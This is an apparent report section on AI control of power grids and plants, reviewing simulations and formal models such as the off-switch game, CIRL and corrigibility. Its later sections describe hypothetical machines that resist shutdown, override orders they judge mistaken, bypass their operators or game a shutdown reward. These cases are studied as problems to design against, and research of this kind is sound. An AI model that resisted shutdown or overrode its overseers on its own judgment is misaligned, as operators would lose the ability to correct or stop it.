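When Tapia and colleagues limited the AI operators to small changes as well, the restriction worked like a rate limit and the collapses stopped. The simulations settled at about −970,000, far better than when they collapsed but much worse than the roughly −15,000 with only a few unrestricted AI operators. Giving operators faster decisions, more reliable communications or a stronger preference for the best option did not cause the collapses.

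These results depend heavily on one model. Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce the earlier study they adapted, so some of the drift may come from their version of it. The model also has no overloaded lines or blackouts, and a bad result in it means only a lower total payoff. Tapia and colleagues recommend human oversight, or using AI where a mistake would have little effect on the rest of the grid.

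### From simulations to real plants

Each of these simulations leaves out something that has caused real accidents. Rafy's grid model calculates power flows but not voltages, so it could not have detected the excess voltage that brought down the Spanish and Portuguese grids in 2025. Xia's model includes voltages, but only as a series of snapshots, so it does not show how a failure spreads from one line to the next in the seconds after an action. NRT-Bench represents its nuclear plant only as text and a simplified set of readings.

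Rare failures are also hard to measure with a small number of tests. The Claude models in Xia's experiment caused no violations in 174 unsafe requests with false data and no misleading note, but this is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 2.1 per cent. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. Engineers would have to repeat these tests after replacing the model, since safeguards that worked for one model in the simulated control room failed for another.

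The shops were real, but their mistakes cost little money and were easy to notice. Their customers often tried to cause trouble, which few people would do at a power station. But a grid operator may have less than a minute to notice and correct a bad decision, while a shop assistant can return unwanted stock at leisure. People can also prevent harm in ways that no simulation included, as when local water managers in California phoned officials and moved excavators to the riverbanks.

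The agents in the infrastructure experiments faced attackers, false data, wrong records and random proposals, but none faced a legitimate operator who kept changing the goal. A test of erratic commands would need a supervisor with full authority who orders more output, cancels the order a minute later and then asks for something incompatible with both. Events in the plant would have to justify some of the changes. Researchers could then count the harmful orders the agent carried out and the necessary ones it refused or delayed.

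## Formal models of when a machine should obey a fallible person

Researchers have used mathematical models to study an operator who is entitled to give orders but sometimes gives bad ones, a case the language-model experiments left out. Most of these models have one machine, one person and one decision, which makes it easy to see what the argument for obedience depends on.

### The off-switch game

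The best-known model comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*. A machine is considering an action that is worth U to a person. The person knows whether U is positive or negative, but the machine has only an estimate. It has three choices:

- It can act at once, which is worth the average of U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth zero.
- It can propose the action and wait. The person then either allows it or switches the machine off.

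A rational person allows the action if U is positive and presses the switch if U is negative. Waiting is therefore at least as good as the better of the other two choices:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Here E is the average over the values the machine thinks U might have. If U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better. The machine doesn't need a built-in rule of obedience, because it learns about U from the person's decision.

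Waiting for the person's decision helps only if that decision depends on U, the value of the action. Suppose the person allows the action with probability q regardless of U. Waiting is then worth q × E[U], which is never more than the better of acting and switching off. Erratic commands come close to this case, so they carry little information about what the machine should do.

### How human error changes the answer

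Suppose an action is worth +1 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. It might be a switching action that usually saves a grid company a little money but occasionally overloads a line. Acting is worth 0.9 − 2, or −1.1 on average, so a machine on its own should do nothing. If a person judges the action correctly with probability p,

value of deferring = 0.9p − 2(1 − p)

The expected value of letting the person decide is more than zero only if p, the probability that the person is right, exceeds about 0.69. A person who is right two times out of three does better than a coin toss, but the machine should still do nothing rather than let that person decide.

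A larger possible loss raises the threshold. For a loss L of at least 9, p must exceed L / (9 + L).

| Possible loss | How often the person must be right |
|---|---|
| 9 | 50% |
| 20 | 69% |
| 100 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 99.1% |

If the loss is smaller than 9, acting at once has a positive average value, so deferring is justified only if its average value is higher. With a loss of 1, this requires the person to be right more than 90 per cent of the time. Deferring is easiest to justify when acting and doing nothing look about equally good.

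The value of deferring to an operator depends on which mistakes they make as well as how often they make them. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) lets the chance of an error depend on whether the action is good or bad. In the grid example, an operator who approves 95 per cent of good actions and stops 60 per cent of harmful ones might be right 91.5 per cent of the time, but deferring to them is worth only 0.055. A more cautious operator who approves 60 per cent of good actions and stops 95 per cent of harmful ones is right only 63.5 per cent of the time, yet deferring to them is worth 0.44.

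People may also make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represent this with the formula

probability of allowing the action = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

where a larger β means a more error-prone person. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, worked out exactly when a machine should defer to such a person. If its estimate of U follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it should defer when

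|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

If the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 2, a β of 1 gives a limit of 2, so the machine defers. Raising β to 3 lowers the limit to 0.67, so the machine acts without asking. A person with a β of 3 would approve an action worth −4 about 21 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for a person with a β of 1.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. A designer could make any machine defer more by making it less certain of its goals, but the researchers found that too much uncertainty makes the machine less useful.

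### Private information and the cost of asking

The person may also lack information that the machine has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe someone who wants a machine to delete some files. The person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the machine knows whether the deletion program suits old or new versions. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the program has these values:

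| | Old program | New program |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always asks, the person does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. If the machine runs old programs without asking and asks only about new ones, the average rises to 1.75. Bypassing the person therefore sometimes gives a better result, even though the person is perfectly rational.

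Telling the person which program it has would be better still, because the person could then avoid both bad combinations, for an average of 2. A grid controller that asks for approval should therefore send its evidence with the request. However, Garber and colleagues found cases in which partial improvements, such as giving the person more information or allowing a little communication, made the machine defer less.

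Asking also takes time and attention. In the grid example, deferring to a person who is right 90 per cent of the time is worth 0.61, so asking is worthwhile only if the time and attention it takes are worth less than that. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the off-switch game to many steps, and at each step the machine can either act or ask.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) adds penalties for asking and for checking, and includes a case where asking about everything is worse than asking selectively. If the machine asks only about risky proposals, the person can infer from the question that a proposal is risky. If it also asks about safe ones, the person cannot tell them apart, and either approves them all or blocks safe ones along with risky ones. The Citigroup trader faced a similar problem with 711 warnings in one window.

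### Literal orders and what people want

In the off-switch game, the machine proposes actions. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) instead models a person who gives orders. It compares a robot that carries out every order with one that treats orders as evidence of what the person wants.

At each step of the simulations, the person ordered one of ten actions. The value of an action depended on ten features, and only the person knew how much each feature mattered. The person sometimes ordered the wrong action. The second robot gradually learned what the person cared about, and eventually disobeyed only when the order was not the best choice.

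Milli and colleagues proved that, with a correct model of the person, the best robot of this kind never does worse on average than an obedient one, and does better if the person makes mistakes. The more error-prone the person is, the larger the eventual gain, but the longer the robot takes to learn from their orders.

A robot that overrides orders it judges mistaken can do worse than an obedient one if its model is wrong. Suppose a manager orders a cooling plant to supply water at 7 °C on eight days out of ten and at 9 °C on the other two. If the two higher settings were slips, a controller that always chose 7 °C would correct them. But the manager may have chosen 9 °C because technicians were repairing a chiller. A controller with no data on repairs would then override the two orders that mattered most.

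In simulations, a robot disobeyed too often when its model left out features that the person cared about, and the person could be worse off than with a robot that followed every order. Adding irrelevant features did much less harm. It made the robot more obedient, but the robot still did better than one that always obeyed.

Milli and colleagues suggest a test for features missing from the robot's model. The robot obeys the first ten orders while checking whether each one is a sensible choice according to its model. If too many look senseless, the robot assumes that its model is wrong and keeps obeying. This protects a manager who has good reasons that aren't captured in the model, but the robot would also keep obeying a manager whose orders really were senseless.

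"Should Robots Be Obedient?" concludes that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but for now should err on the side of obedience. Its calculations count only results, so they leave out the democratic objection that an elected official may have the right to make a poor decision.

### When the machine's own goals are wrong

The off-switch game is based on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a framework in which a machine learns a person's goals by interacting with them. The game assumes that the machine correctly interprets a person's decision as evidence about U. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming error can break this assumption.

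In Carey's example, an action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. One machine in ten has a plus sign where there should be a minus, so it values the disastrous action at +54. It ignores an order to shut down because it values the action above stopping in either case. Disaster follows in 5 per cent of all cases, which lowers the average result by 2.5. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the person expects to lose overall, whatever orders they give.

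If the machine is hard-coded to obey a shutdown order, the person can average 0.9. The problem returns if the machine can avoid the situation in which the button works. Carey therefore recommends a small, separate shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even if the rest of the program is badly wrong. A boiler's overheating switch has the same advantage.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, had already argued that uncertainty about goals is not enough to make a system corrigible, meaning that it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it. They imagine a machine instructed to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It may be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and study the question carefully, but it would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people.

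They also examined rewarding the machine for shutting down. If the reward is too small, the machine gains by stopping people from pressing the button. If it is too large, the machine gains by provoking them to press it. A method called utility indifference sets the reward so that the machine expects the same value either way, but it has flaws of its own:

- Suppose the machine scores 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the coin is worth 5. If the machine builds an arm that presses its own off button after tails, the formula credits it with 10, because the button now stays unpressed only after heads.
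- The machine would not accept even a tiny cost to ensure that other equipment it programs obeys the off button.

*CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a later reply on the Alignment Forum, accepts that such errors are a real problem but questions whether strict corrigibility is desirable, because a household robot that asked permission before touching each plate would be almost useless. The post also describes other ways the off-switch result can fail. In a game of 100 rounds, for example, a machine ordered to shut down after one bad proposal may do better by staying on and proposing something else. Adding a "wait" command solves this by letting the person reject one proposal without ending all future work.

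A harder problem is that a machine no longer has a reason to defer once it has learned all it can about a person's preferences. That may be harmless if it has learned them correctly, but if it has not, the person's further objections will not correct it.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a rule that forbids the machine to disable, hide or press its off switch, or to choose any move expected to reduce human control more than doing nothing would. The rule protects the switch even when the machine calculates that using it would be a mistake, but designers still have to define and measure a loss of control.

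These models have one machine, while a grid may have many. Agrawal and colleagues found that if two machines each defer to people when acting alone, they also defer when acting together, as long as the effects of their actions simply add up. They can stop deferring when the actions interact, as when one extra power station relieves a shortage but two overload a line.

### Three regions that keep outvoting one another

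A machine that follows a majority vote can receive erratic commands even when each voter's preferences are steady, as with the flatmates' thermostat. Suppose a grid is 300 MW short, and the authorities of three regions vote on how to share the power cuts. Each wants the smallest possible cut for its own region.

| Plan | Cut in the north | Cut in the east | Cut in the south |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 MW | 200 MW | 100 MW |
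| 2 | 100 MW | 0 MW | 200 MW |
| 3 | 200 MW | 100 MW | 0 MW |

If plan 1 is in force, the east and the south both prefer plan 3, so a machine that follows the majority switches to it. The north and the east then vote for plan 2, and after that the north and the south vote for plan 1 again. The machine could keep switching forever, even though every vote is sensible and nothing about the grid has changed. Each switch cuts off another 200 MW of customers in one region.

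Adding an equal split of 100 MW each would not end the switching if the authorities could propose any plan, because two regions could always agree to move another 20 MW onto the third. But if they vote on a single number, such as a temperature, and each prefers whichever setting is closer to its own ideal, the majority settles on the middle ideal.

Even two commanders who keep adjusting to each other's choices may never settle. *Interacting Principal-Agent Games* (2026) discusses an example by the economist Roger Myerson in which two principals, people with agents working for them, choose among options A, B and C. If the second always chooses C, the first does best to choose A or B based on their agent's report. The second then does best to do the same. The first then does best to always choose C, so the second returns to C and the cycle repeats.

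There are several ways to stop the three regions' switching, each with a drawback.

Fixed priority gives one authority the final say. If the north ranks highest, plan 1 stays in force and the machine never has to wait for a vote. But the east bears a 200 MW cut for as long as the shortage lasts, and nobody can correct the north's mistakes. The machine also has to change plans whenever the north changes its mind.

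A minimum holding time keeps the voting but limits how often the machine can change plans. If each plan must last six hours, the machine switches at most four times a day, and each region's cut averages 100 MW over a full cycle. If another power station fails during those six hours, the machine must be able to increase the total cut at once, so the rule could fix only each region's share of the cut and let the total change.

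The right holding time depends on the system. A power grid needs enough time to settle, but a longer holding time can be worse for the climate, because switching aerosol cooling on and off every decade disturbs it far more than switching every year.

Keeping the present setting until everyone agrees also prevents switching, but under plan 1 the north has no cuts and would veto any change. Whoever chooses the first setting gains a lasting advantage, so the authorities would have good reason to rush. The rule is also dangerous if the present setting becomes unsafe while they argue.

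A charge for each change, like the penalty Lohmann attached to overruling a central banker, would end the cycle if it outweighed the 100 MW that each member of the majority gains. A holding time shares the burden most fairly in a shortage lasting several days. There is no time for a vote in an emergency lasting seconds, so the authorities have to agree on an order of priority beforehand.

### Why commanders exaggerate

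A machine that combines people's wishes instead of choosing between them rewards exaggeration. Suppose a thermostat averages two flatmates' requests. One wants 18 °C and the other 23 °C, so honest requests give 20.5 °C. The second flatmate can get 23 °C by asking for 28 °C, and the first can respond by asking for less. If the dial runs from 10 to 30 °C, they end up requesting 10 °C and 30 °C, and the dial's limits keep the room at 20 °C.

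Changing the formula does not remove the problem in general. Gibbard's theorem, a result in voting theory, implies that any rule for choosing among three or more outcomes will sometimes reward tactical behaviour, unless it leaves the choice to one person or to chance.

Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, examined whether people would be more honest with a machine if misleading it reduced their own reward. In their model, people first choose actions for themselves and receive the rewards. The machine watches these choices, then acts to maximise everyone's total reward. To mislead it, a person must first choose an action that is worse for themselves.

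*Multi-Principal Assistance Games: Definition and Collegial Mechanisms* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) shows that people reveal their preferences if they have to earn a large enough share of the rewards through their own work. Suppose someone gives up 2 units of reward a day for ten days to mislead the machine, then gains 1 unit a day once it takes over. That person comes out ahead if the machine then runs for more than 20 days. A grid controller may run for years, so people would have to keep doing a substantial part of the work themselves.

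### Refusing to act and refusing to stop

If a machine refuses to act, people can usually examine its reasons, change its limits or do the job themselves. But they may no longer be able to correct a machine that refuses to stop, or to fix the fault that made it refuse. A designer can therefore allow a machine to reject an order to open a valve while never allowing it to resist an order to switch off.

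Comparing risks only by their numbers can obscure this difference. Suppose a controller estimates a 1 in 100 chance that it is faulty, and an operator is right 95 per cent of the time about whether to stop it. When the operator orders a stop, the chance of a fault rises only to about 16 per cent. A controller that weighed expected harm would obey only if a fault would do more than about five times as much harm as an unnecessary stop.

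If the controller put the chance of a fault at 1 in 10,000, the harm would have to be more than 500 times as great. A faulty controller could easily make that estimate, so the off switch has to work whatever the controller calculates.

The off-switch game assigns shutdown a value of zero, but stopping can be dangerous in practice. Soares and colleagues imagine a machine that receives a shutdown order while constructing a building. Letting go of its heavy machinery at once could endanger people nearby, and dismantling the unfinished building could take hours or days. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) says that a corrigible system will not resist shutdown "when safe shutdown procedures are already designed and ready to execute."

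Engineers can avoid much of this danger by separating the AI controller from the equipment it runs, so that a fallback takes over when the AI is switched off, as in Google's data centres. Similarly, governments should be able to switch off an AI that manages aerosol cooling while a simpler program keeps the aircraft spraying.

An order to ground all the aircraft would warm the planet by ending the cooling they provide. A limit on how quickly anyone can withdraw that cooling should therefore apply to the order, even though it sounds like an order to stop. The fallback program would have to enforce the same limit, or officials could get around it by switching off the AI first.

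An operator who repeatedly stopped and restarted a controller could still disturb the plant with each handover. Delaying each restart would reduce the disturbance without slowing any order to stop.
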